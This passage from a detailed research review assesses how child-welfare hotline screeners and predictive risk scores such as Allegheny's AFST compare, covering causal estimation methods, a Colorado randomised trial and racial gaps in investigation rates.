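Here $\hat{s}_0(X_i)$ is the predicted risk if staff close referral $i$, and $\hat{\pi}(X_i)$ is the estimated chance that they screen it in. The second part corrects the predictions using what happened after closed referrals, giving extra weight to those that closely resemble investigated ones. The estimate is "doubly robust" because it remains sound as long as either the risk model or the model of staff decisions is right.

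The ordinary model looked better in the usual test against recorded outcomes, but in the doubly robust test the alternative did better and the ordinary model underestimated risk. The researchers then checked which model would have picked out children who later entered placement. With half of all calls screened in, the alternative caught 73% of these children and the ordinary model caught about 50%, the same as choosing calls at random.

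A difference that large shows how badly the usual way of testing can mislead. But the check uses placement as a sign of high risk, so it is sound only if caseworkers and judges were mostly right about which children to remove.

The estimate also depends on three assumptions about the data. One family's investigation must not affect another family's outcome, and every kind of referral must have some chance of being closed. The demanding assumption is exchangeability, which means that among referrals with the same records, those that staff closed and those they investigated would have had the same average outcome if all had been closed:

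$$Y(0) \perp T \mid X.$$

This assumption, called exchangeability, fails when screeners act on useful information that the data lack. If a screener closes a referral because the dangerous father is in jail, and the data omit that fact, the child was safer than the records suggest. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test exchangeability, but think it may be reasonable because their data capture most of what screeners use. The data include the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger, which reflect part of what the caller said.

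In the invented example, if all 200 referrals have identical records, staff had a 30% chance of closing each one, so each closed referral counts as 3.3. The six placements among the closed referrals then become an estimated 20 out of 200, or 10%. That estimate is correct if investigation triples the chance of placement. If staff instead closed the safer cases, the true figure is 48, or 24%.

To use this method, researchers have to assume that screeners' private information makes no difference, so the method cannot show whether that information is useful. It can improve a risk model, but it cannot settle whether an override was wise. Guerdan and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally. Extra information gives a human a chance to improve on the model, but when the human's decision affects the outcome, that information also distorts the data researchers would use to measure the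 improvement. This problem does not arise when the decision cannot affect the outcome, as when someone identifies an object in a picture.

Some research designs depend less on exchangeability. Guerdan and colleagues list one that uses differences between strict and lenient decision-makers. If a hotline assigned calls at random, researchers could compare families whose calls went to a screener who investigates 60% of calls with families whose calls went to one who investigates 40%. In Allegheny, however, the calls a screener receives depend on the shift.

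*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses another option, comparing people on either side of a score cutoff. Families just below and just above the high-risk threshold should be nearly alike, so a difference in their later outcomes could show the effect of investigating. But the comparison works only if investigations rise sharply at the threshold, and Allegheny staff have often closed flagged referrals and investigated unflagged ones. It would also show little about families far from the threshold, such as one with a score of 8.

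### Correcting for a poor measure of harm

Even a perfect estimate of placement under both decisions would not be an estimate of harm. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, try to correct both problems together. For decision $t$, let $\eta_t^*$ be the true rate of harm, $\alpha_t$ the chance that the proxy records harm where there was none, and $\beta_t$ the chance that it misses real harm. The recorded rate is then

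$$\eta_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\eta_t^* + \alpha_t\,(1-\eta_t^*).$$

The errors can differ between investigated and closed referrals. Suppose that in the example no unharmed child enters placement, while 75% of harmed children do if staff investigate and only 25% do if staff close the referral. The 30% placement rate among investigated children then means that 40% were harmed, and so does the 10% rate among the others. The closed cases looked safer only because the agency was less likely to discover harm in them.

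The researchers found a similar pattern in data from a medical care programme, where an algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients without high need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those enrolled, presumably because closer supervision had raised the enrolled patients' costs. An open child-welfare case also brings closer supervision, so placement could easily have the same defect, although the researchers did not test their method on child-welfare data.

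Tests of the method used simulated data and data from randomised trials of health insurance and job training. In one simulation, the proxy missed 40% of true outcomes. A model that accounted for the decision but not for the missed outcomes was right 51% of the time. Given the correct error rates, the method was right 74% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcomes.

The error rates are hard to find. The researchers estimate them from outside knowledge, such as a group known to have no risk, a group certain to have the outcome, or the true rate in the whole population. In the insurance and job-training data, no group was certain to have the outcome, and the method performed poorly when the researchers assumed that one was. For child maltreatment, official counts don't capture the true population rate. The method also requires exchangeability, so it doesn't correct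 for private information.

### When screeners agree with one another

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues treat some screening decisions as correct answers. They trained a model to predict screeners' decisions on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed. For some referrals, the model could predict the decision with at least 95% confidence. Each referral had only one screener, so the researchers checked how much each prediction depended on any one screener's past decisions. They kept only the predictions that reflected a broad consensus.

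The researchers then trained a new risk model on screeners' decisions for referrals where screeners would almost certainly agree, and on placement for the rest. The quarter of investigated referrals that this model ranked highest included considerably more substantiated cases and more families who received services than the top quarter from a model trained on placement alone. The new model predicted placement about as well. This suggests that screeners recognise kinds of need that placement does not capture.

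The approach is useful when screeners almost always close a certain kind of referral. No statistical adjustment can recover the outcomes of investigations that never happened, but the screeners' agreement may itself contain information. The danger is that they may all be wrong in the same way. The researchers simulated this with emergency-room patients whom experts had to prioritise. Learning from the experts' agreement raised the model's AUC from about 0.80 to 0.86 when their errors varied, but the AUC fell to 0.60 when every expert turned away all women.

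Private information does not invalidate the method, because the consensus includes only referrals where the model can predict the decision with near certainty from the records. Referrals where the decision depends on what callers say fall outside it, which leaves only the easy cases. An override based on a fact that only the screener knows is almost by definition excluded, so the method cannot show whether that override was right.

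### Ranges instead of single answers

Some newer studies avoid strong assumptions by reporting the full range of answers that the data allow. If staff had investigated all 200 referrals in the example, the 42 placements they saw would have been joined by 0 to 60 more, for a placement rate between 21% and 51%. If they had closed all 200, the rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 73%. These ranges hold no matter what the screeners knew, but they are too wide to show whether the overrides were good.

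Even wide ranges can be enough to show that an algorithm could be improved. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to test whether an existing algorithm could be more accurate for two groups without becoming less fair, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be. If the algorithm fails the test, they can construct a better one. Their examples come from bail, lending and health care, and they are still preparing applications to real data.

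Researchers can narrow the ranges if they can put a limit on how much private information matters. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) bases this limit partly on the views of experts in the field and requires the score to perform well across all the possibilities within it. Suppose experts agreed that, without an investigation, the 140 investigated children were at least as likely as the 60 others to enter placement, but at most twice as likely. Their placement rate would then have been between 10% and 20% if staff had closed the referrals, so investigation would account for 10 to 20 percentage points of the 30% that researchers saw. Good choices by staff could not then explain the whole difference. But the hotline's records cannot confirm the experts' judgement of "at most twice".

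A more direct solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with the risk of the worst results, includes a method for choosing the outcomes that would reduce uncertainty most for a given cost. Allegheny could start by using its field-screen visits to check a random sample of high-scoring referrals that staff intended to close. This would tell the county something about the cases now missing from the data, but the visits would intrude on those families and might change the outcomes being measured.

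*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) examines a setting like the hotline, in which an adviser proposes alternatives to what the decision-maker is doing. It concludes that even in this setting, judging the quality of decisions is difficult and "sometimes impossible". The analysis assumes that consequences appear immediately, whereas the AFST predicts placements up to two years away.

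### Risk and the benefit of investigating

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems and knew each child's true risk. They would still not know which families to investigate, because the benefit of an investigation is the harm it prevents:

$$P(Y^*(0)=1) - P(Y^*(1)=1).$$

Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm. The agency has already visited the family four times and offered all the help it has, so a fifth visit would lower the risk only to 38%. Another child has a 15% chance of harm, but an investigation would lower it to 5% because the mother would accept addiction treatment if someone offered it. A risk score would rank the first child far higher, but an investigation would reduce the second child's risk by five times as many percentage points.

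Coston and colleagues distinguish between helping the cases at highest risk and helping those that would respond most to help. They place child-welfare screening in the first category because agencies have a duty to respond to any significant suspicion that a child is in danger. That duty is a good reason not to rank families by expected benefit alone. If a standard visit would do little for a child in serious danger, the family probably needs a different kind of response, and closing the referral would be hard to defend.

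Still, considering whether a family would benefit from an investigation explains some overrides that look like mistakes when scores are compared with placements. One example is the plan to close the referral about the child already in custody. Scores also cannot show which families would benefit. The first version's placement model forecast only $Y(1)$, but a benefit is a difference between two outcomes. Placement data don't even show whether an investigation helped or harmed, since one that leads to a removal may have rescued a child or broken up a family that could have managed with help.

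Guerdan and colleagues recommend the oracle test, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts its target perfectly and asks what problems remain. A screener with a perfect AFST would know that a child would enter foster care within two years, but would still not know whether sending an investigator today would prevent that, hasten it or make no difference.

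## Do screeners with a score decide better than either alone?

To achieve complementarity, screeners with a score must beat both screeners without one and an algorithm-only policy, a hypothetical rule that investigates the referrals with the highest scores. To compare the three, researchers need a loss $L$, a number that is large when staff close a referral about a child in danger and smaller when they investigate a family needlessly. If $D_H$ stands for screeners' decisions without a score, $D_M$ for the algorithm-only policy and $D_{HM}$ for screeners with a score, complementarity means that

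$$E[L(D_{HM})] < \min\big(E[L(D_H)],\; E[L(D_M)]\big).$$

Which policy does better can depend on how much worse it is to miss a child than to make a needless visit. In this invented example, each policy handles the same 1,000 referrals, and a needless visit has a weight of 1.

| | Children in danger missed | Needless visits | Loss if a miss costs 2 | Loss if a miss costs 10 | Loss if a miss costs 30 |
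|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone | 20 | 250 | 290 | 450 | 850 |
| Score alone | 12 | 330 | 354 | 450 | 690 |
| Screeners with the score | 14 | 290 | 318 | 430 | 710 |

Which policy does best depends on how much worse it is to miss a child than to make a needless visit. If a miss is 2 times as bad, screeners do best without the score. If it is 10 times as bad, screeners with the score do best, and if it is 30 times as bad, following the score alone does best. This weight doesn't matter when two policies investigate the same number of families, because the one that misses fewer children also makes fewer needless visits.

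### Same records, different decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that is easier to pass. Let $X$ be the model's inputs, $D$ the human's decision and $Y$ the outcome. If the human knows nothing useful beyond $X$, then among people with identical inputs the decision should be unrelated to the outcome:

$$Y \perp D \mid X.$$

The researchers check this by pairing people whose inputs match and swapping the two decisions in randomly chosen pairs. If the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones, the human seems to have added nothing. If they nearly always fit worse, the human was probably using information outside $X$.

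Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals calculate a risk score from nine facts. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right about 55%, whereas a rule that admitted everyone scoring above 7 was right about 79%. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. The doctors could distinguish patients whom the score treated as the same. (The rule was not the safer policy, since it missed 27% of the patients who needed hospital care and the doctors missed about 1%.)

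A person can therefore have useful information that a model lacks and still be right less often than the model. Passing the test shows that the two together could do better than either alone, but only if someone combines their information well.

The test doesn't allow for decisions that change the outcome, a limitation that Alur and colleagues acknowledge. At the hotline, this would cause errors in both directions. If investigations make placement more likely, investigated children will enter care more often than children with the same records whose referrals were closed, and even screeners who chose at random would seem to have expertise. If the outcome is injury and screeners pick out the children in most danger, investigations that keep those children safe might leave the two groups with equal injury rates, and the screeners would seem to have no expertise.

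### What Allegheny's records can compare

Allegheny has records of screeners' decisions made without a score before August 2016 and with one afterwards. The county never screened calls by score alone, so any result for an algorithm-only policy comes from a simulation.

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) measured how well the model alone predicted placement. On 14,417 child records held back for testing, a copy of the first placement model had an AUC of 74%, somewhat above the county's corrected figure of 70%. The best alternative tested, which combines many decision trees, reached 80%. With a cutoff at the highest-risk quarter, the copy flagged 54% of the children who later entered placement and 20% of those who did not. If 130 of 1,000 investigated children enter placement, about the historical rate, this cutoff would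 flag about 244 children, 70 of whom would enter placement.

These figures cannot show whether the model does better than screeners. The test included only children whom staff had screened in, so the screeners "caught" every placement. The researchers say early checks were encouraging for children whom staff screened out and soon afterwards screened in, but those children are a small and unusual part of the closed referrals.

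The study also describes a weakness in screening before the county adopted the tool. Of the children staff screened out, 53% were reported again within two years. The county reviewed cases that ended in a critical incident and found many in which staff had closed several calls about the same family. Each decision was defensible by itself, but the full history suggested that the agency should have stepped in. A score built from that history could plausibly help.

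In 11,157 referrals after the launch, staff screened out fewer families as the score rose, and the screen-out rate dropped sharply at 18. But decisions followed the screeners' own ratings much more closely than the AFST score. Chouldechova and colleagues multiplied each screener's ratings for risk and safety and found no clear association between the product and the score.

Combining two unrelated signals can improve a decision a great deal if both contain real information about the child, but it makes the decision worse if one of them is mostly noise. The study doesn't include outcomes that would show which case applies. The faulty scores, which nobody had yet discovered, probably also weakened the association. Supervisors differed in how often they overrode the mandatory flag, which suggests that some overrides depended on who was on duty as well as on the family.

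### The county's own evaluation

In December 2015, before the tool launched, the county requested outside bids to evaluate it, and later gave the contract to a team at Stanford University (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). The resulting report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compares about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. Its main method is an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before a change and then checks for a jump or a new slope afterwards. January 2015 was a good starting date because a state law that increased calls by broadening the duty to report abuse had taken effect on 31 December 2014.

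Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a screen-in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

| Outcome | Change after the launch |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of screen-ins | Rose, then lost part of the gain over time |
| Accuracy of screen-outs | May have fallen slightly, mostly for children aged 4 to 6 |
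| Share of children screened in | Had been falling, then stopped falling |
| Consistency between 11 busy screeners | No significant change |

The gain in screen-in accuracy faded fastest for Black children. The loss for children aged 4 to 6 may have come from the new field-screen rule, which no longer covered that age group automatically. The evaluators note that some of their comparisons of consistency probably had too few referrals to detect a change.

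This is modest evidence that screeners with a score chose investigations better than screeners without one. The evaluators could not separate the score's effect from that of the policies introduced with it. Staff also investigated more children than the earlier trend predicted, so the comparison depends partly on how harmful one considers a needless visit. The accuracy measure also relies on re-referrals, so a second call from a hostile relative can make a pointless investigation count as accurate and a sensible closure count as a mistake. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the county dropped its own re-referral predictions for a similar reason.

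The study and the gain also date from the period of faulty scores, so the evaluation shows what happened when screeners worked with a faulty tool. A sound one might have helped more. For the second version, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) added longer-term goals, including fewer later referrals and removals. These outcomes also depend on callers and on the agency's own decisions.

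### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score helps comes from Grimon and Mills's *Better Together*, which reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The February 2026 version covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. When a household was first reported, software randomly assigned it to have a score available or not. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again, so the researchers could follow families with and without a score across repeated reports.

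Teams of about five workers decided whether to investigate. They read the caller's account aloud, checked the score if there was one, and then talked until they agreed. Nobody had to use the score, but the notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. Like the first AFST, the model predicted foster care placement within two years and left out the current allegation.

Grimon and Mills judged the decisions by hospital records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit for each child, starting 30 days after the household entered the trial, and combined them into a harm index. If $y_{ik}$ is child $i$'s number of visits of kind $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation in the group without scores, the index is

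$$H_i = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{y_{ik}-\bar{y}_k}{s_k},$$

where $c$ rescales the result so that it also has a standard deviation of 1 in that group. A rare kind of visit, such as one for deliberate injury, thus counts as much as a common one.

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
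| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 30%, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families, and it counts as an improvement however one weighs needless investigations.

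This is a real experiment with an outcome that child-welfare staff do not record, and all six kinds of visit became less common. But the statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to almost zero, and none of the six reductions is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The researchers registered the six counts in advance, but not the index that combines them. Four other ways of combining the counts gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. Some children's status also changed by mistake, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the estimate falls to 0.041 (p = 0.10).

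The effect was largest among the most severely harmed children. Access to the score reduced the share of children in the worst 1% of the index by 60% (p = 0.004). The sample sizes imply about 31 such children in the group without scores and about 16 in the slightly larger group with scores. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison either, and a few dozen cases are weak evidence for a claim about extreme harm.

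Two checks make it less likely that chance or a change in hospital use explains the result. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to open it but found it unavailable, and these children fared about the same as the group without scores. Total hospital visits barely changed, so families do not seem to have been avoiding hospitals.

The score had no detectable effect on removals or later referrals in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable change in removals. Someone evaluating the score from the agency's records alone would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

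### Better choices at the same score

The teams seem to have improved by choosing differently among children with similar scores, rather than by investigating more high-scoring children. Without the tool, they investigated nearly the same share of children at every score, and the tool hardly changed that.

Grimon and Mills infer that teams with access to a score investigated children who were in more danger than those investigated by teams without one. Their evidence comes from children whose first referral was closed without an investigation. These children scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on an index of later harm when the team had access to a score. Random assignment should make the two groups of referred children equally at risk to begin with, and nobody investigated the closed referrals, so the difference should come from which referrals the teams closed. If the children in closed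 referrals were safer, the investigated ones must have been in more danger.

That difference is significant only at the 10% level, but other results point the same way. Investigators, who normally did not know the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in by teams with the tool and 6% of those screened in by teams without it. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the tool tended to investigate those with fewer harm-related hospital visits in the previous six months. This tendency disappeared with the tool, although the teams could not see medical records.

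If the first decision accounts for the whole gain, each investigation must have had a large benefit. About 30% of the children were investigated, so for harm to fall by an average of 0.05 standard deviations across all children, investigations must have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per investigated child than they did without the tool. That is over a third of the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not. An effect that large is possible, particularly if a few children avoided very severe harm, but its size is one reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

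The gains came mainly from difficult referrals. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 when the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and made no difference otherwise. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit.

### What the discussion notes show

To find out how a score could help teams that did not follow it, Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that workers typed during their meetings. They used a language model to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics and tried to predict from the topics whether a team had access to the score. The predictions had an AUC of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, so discussions differed slightly between teams with and without the score.

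They then looked for two groups of words in the notes. With the tool, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The researchers suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left workers more time to consider what had changed and who was looking after the children. Teams may also have considered how much an investigation would help, as well as the risk.

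This is a reasonable account of how private information and a score could work together, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. A team that has just seen a score based on family history will naturally write "prior" more often, whether or not it is thinking more clearly. The notes also vary widely in detail, and the researchers chose the word groups with the tool's design in mind.

This account is compatible with the Douglas County transcripts, in which scores seldom changed anyone's mind. If a score influences workers by directing their attention to custody or a recent change, the transcripts would not show anyone visibly deferring to it. Timing may matter too, because teams in the larger trial saw the score before they deliberated, while teams in Douglas County did not.

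### Would the score have done better alone?

No group in the trial had investigations decided by the score alone, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of risk. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started from the group without scores and compared each team's actual decision with what the rule would have required.

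| Team's decision | Algorithm-only policy | Harm assumed under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Close | Close | As recorded |
| Investigate | Close | As recorded |
| Close | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit |

The third row favours the policy, because it assumes that children whom the teams investigated would have been no worse off without the visit. In the last row, the researchers try a range of values for the benefit of an investigation. If a child's recorded harm is $y_i$ and the benefit is $R$, the estimate is

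$$\max(y_i - R,\; H_{\min}),$$

where $H_{\min}$ is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. An investigation thus cannot help a child who would have come to no recorded harm.

For any benefit below one standard deviation, children fared better when teams had the score than they would have under this favourable version of the algorithm-only policy, but the difference is not statistically significant. For larger benefits, children fared about equally well under the two approaches.

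The paper concludes that humans and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. That is probably right for this model and this measure of harm, because the true algorithm-only result should be worse than the estimate. The paper attributes the gains to investigations protecting children, and if so, cancelling the teams' investigations would have harmed some of them. But the estimated results are nearly equal, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about which way the assumptions bias the comparison. The model also didn't use the current allegation, and one with access to the caller's account might do better.

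A second calculation concerns whether teams should have relied on the score a little more. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated had later harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring staff to investigate every 20 might have protected some of them. With the tool, the figure was only about 0.1, although teams investigated 20s at about the same rate as before. Teams that saw the score had apparently become better at identifying which of these children they could safely leave uninvestigated, so a mandatory rule would have helped less. The drop in later harm is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.07).

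The researchers also simulated an "oracle" that investigates the 30% of children who later came to the most harm. The oracle would do better than the teams with scores if an investigation reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation. Nobody could know in advance which children those are, but the result suggests that a better model, or better use of this one, could improve on the teams' decisions.

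### The result for Black children

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points in the main regression (60 in the paper's text). The gap shrank to about 2 points when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted teams to compare these children with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

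The researchers advise caution, since only 170 children, or 3.6% of the sample, were recorded as Black. Some groups in the comparison have as few as 23 children, so one child can change a rate by more than four percentage points. Siblings also share the same decision. The researchers' preregistered analysis, which uses the full 1-to-20 score, gives a smaller reduction of 23 points for the lowest scores, with a standard error of 20. The estimates for harm to Black children are even less certain. The effect is worth testing in a county with more Black families, but the trial gives little basis for predicting its size there.

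### Smaller effects elsewhere

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the randomised trial in Douglas County. According to *Better Together*'s summary of their results, discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what later happened to children.

The trial's design made such effects harder to find. Access to the score depended on the team and the day, so a family screened without a score in March could be screened with one in June. If half the teams had access, a family referred three times had a one-in-eight chance of never being screened with the tool. Any lasting benefit would appear in both groups and so be hidden in the comparison. The trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the reduction in hospital visits, though giving workers a score may still have little observable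 effect.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a third county, in the western United States, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and moved some families to a less intrusive form of assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded after the first months.

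This comparison is much weaker than a randomised trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, but the researchers could not check whether this gap existed before the tool was introduced, because they had no records from that period showing which meetings were held in the morning and which in the afternoon. The results for later referrals are also inconsistent. There were fewer when teams used the tool in one analysis and more in another.

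Haim and Vaithianathan also found that a policy based on the score alone would have predicted removals within two years better than the staff's actual decisions did. (Vaithianathan led the development of the AFST and of a similar tool in Colorado.) That measure suits the model because its developers trained it to predict removals, while staff were deciding whether the current report met the legal standard for an investigation. In the larger trial, which measured hospital visits, teams with a score did at least as well as the score alone. Much of the disagreement over whether staff and scores work better together is therefore about what screening is meant to achieve.

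### Would Allegheny see the same gain?

The Colorado trial shows that a similar score can help people make better decisions, but several differences make it risky to apply the result to Pittsburgh.

In Colorado, about five people discussed each referral. In Allegheny, one screener prepares it and one supervisor reviews it. In a group, someone is more likely to notice that the score reflects old history, or to ask who has custody. Teams could plausibly do better than individuals for this reason, but Grimon and Mills could not compare the two. When they compared larger teams with smaller ones, they found no clear difference in harm.

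Using fewer kinds of data does not seem to have hurt the Colorado model. It relied mainly on child-welfare history and lacked Allegheny's wide range of jail and behavioural health records, but its developers trained it on about 500,000 child records from across the state. Its AUC of 76% equals that of the AFST's second version. The narrower data may have helped the teams, since workers knew what the score covered and could concentrate on what it left out, whereas many Allegheny staff did not know what their own score covered.

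The most troubling difference between Allegheny and Colorado is Allegheny's mandatory flag and its successor, the high-risk protocol. Colorado's teams could ignore the score without explaining why, and part of their gain seems to have come from choosing well among the children with the highest scores. Allegheny staff must justify closing a referral with such a high score, and they feel pressure not to do it often. If this pressure leads them to investigate children they could safely have left alone, they lose time that Colorado's teams could spend on others. Investigating by default may still catch some dangerous referrals that a hurried screener would close. Judging by the Colorado figures, it would probably help most where staff don't look at the score.

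Allegheny could test this without withdrawing the tool. For referrals with scores of 18 or more, the county could randomly assign households so that staff see either the high-risk label and its default or only the number, and then compare the children's later hospital visits. The county already linked hospital records to its referrals for the study of injuries, so the outcome data would not have to come from the agency whose decisions are being tested.

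## Do screeners' overrides narrow racial and income gaps?

Screeners who had the score investigated Black and white children at much more similar rates than a policy based on the score alone, with no overrides, would have. It is less certain that the rates became more similar after the hotline adopted the score in August 2016. Both comparisons use the screen-in gap, which is the difference in percentage points between two groups' screen-in rates. If staff investigate 50% of Black children and 43% of white children, the gap is 7 points.

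### Screeners with the tool and the score alone

Using the recalculated scores, Cheng and colleagues worked out what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every discretionary referral scoring 15 or more and closed the rest. They chose this threshold because the screen labelled those scores "high risk", and because the county would have investigated about as many children under this rule as it did under staff's decisions.

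Stapleton and colleagues then repeated their analysis with the county's corrected data. Besides using the new identifier for each child, they adopted the county's newer way of marking families with an open case and left out referrals from truancy courts. The last column of the table shows the gaps they found before the correction.

| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap | Gap before correction |
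|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Algorithm-only policy | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20.0 |

The correction barely changed the difference between the bottom two rows. In both analyses, the gap was about 11 points smaller when staff made the decisions.

Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show whether staff or an algorithm-only policy is more accurate. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the child entered placement within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as accurate if neither happened. They first found that the algorithm-only policy was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%.

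The accuracy rate would be a poor measure even with perfect records. Most referred children have neither outcome, so nearly every additional investigation lowers the rate. Based on the counts in the first analysis, a hotline that closed every referral would have been "accurate" for about 78% of children, if their outcomes had stayed the same.

### Holding the number of investigations fixed

The algorithm-only policy in the table would also have led to investigations of more children than staff decisions did. With the corrected data, it would have screened in 58% of all children. Among Black and white children, it would have screened in 59%, while staff screened in about 47%. Before the correction, these rates were closer, at 62% for the policy and 58% for staff, so the new data removed one of the reasons for choosing a cutoff of 15.

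The cutoff matters because it changes the size of the gap. These figures come from the corrected counts:

| Hypothetical rule | All children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate only if the placement score is 18 or more | 26% | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Investigate if the score is 15 or more | 58% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Investigate if the score is 10 or more | 82% | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |

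A rule that investigated as many children as staff did would fall between the top two rows, so its gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that a cutoff of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any cutoff from 10 upwards. In their first analysis, however, the staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at all of those cutoffs.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by holding the screen-in rate fixed. If the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen those with the highest scores, it would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others. Staff using the tool screened in 62% and 53%. The gap is 15 points for the score alone and 9 for staff, so the extra investigations cannot explain most of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

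De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated this gap from the scores shown to screeners. If the fault erased more history for Black families than for others, the gap would have been larger than 15 points with correct scores.

### Frequent overrides shrink a gap by themselves

Cheng and colleagues looked at which decisions made the staff's racial gap smaller. In their first data set, the children whom the rule would have screened in but staff screened out made up 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. This could mean staff were more willing to override a high score for a Black family.

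But those are percentages of all the children in each group, and many more Black children had high scores in the first place. Dividing by the number of children whom staff could have treated that way gives a different picture:

| First data set | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more | 71% | 51% |
| Of these, screened out by staff | 31% | 35% |
| Score below 15 | 29% | 49% |
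| Of these, screened in by staff | 45% | 40% |

In both score ranges, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white one. Part of this difference may be because Black children's scores were higher within the top range. Even so, the table shows no sign that staff were more lenient with Black families with high scores.

The gap shrank because staff overrode the rule so often for everyone. Suppose they investigate a share $h$ of children with high scores and a share $\ell$ of the rest, whatever the child's race. If $q_B$ and $q_W$ are the shares of Black and white children with high scores, the gap is

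$$(h-\ell)\,(q_B-q_W).$$

If staff investigated every child with a high score and no others, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would be 20 points, the same as the gap in how often they score high. Staff actually investigated about 65% of white children with high scores and 40% of white children with lower scores. Applying those rates to both groups would produce a gap of about 5 points. The actual gap was 9 points, and the other 4 came from investigating Black children more often than white children in the same score range.

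A screener who decided by tossing a coin would have $h=\ell$ and no gap, so a smaller gap than the algorithm-only policy's does not prove good judgement. It shows that staff relied heavily on factors other than the score, and that those factors differed less by race than the score did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' regression gives a similar result. Among referrals with the same assessed score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high when a referral involved a Black child. This ratio was nearly the same at every score, so rising scores affected decisions about equally for both groups. The researchers conclude that staff did not reduce the gap by following the tool more for one race than for the other.

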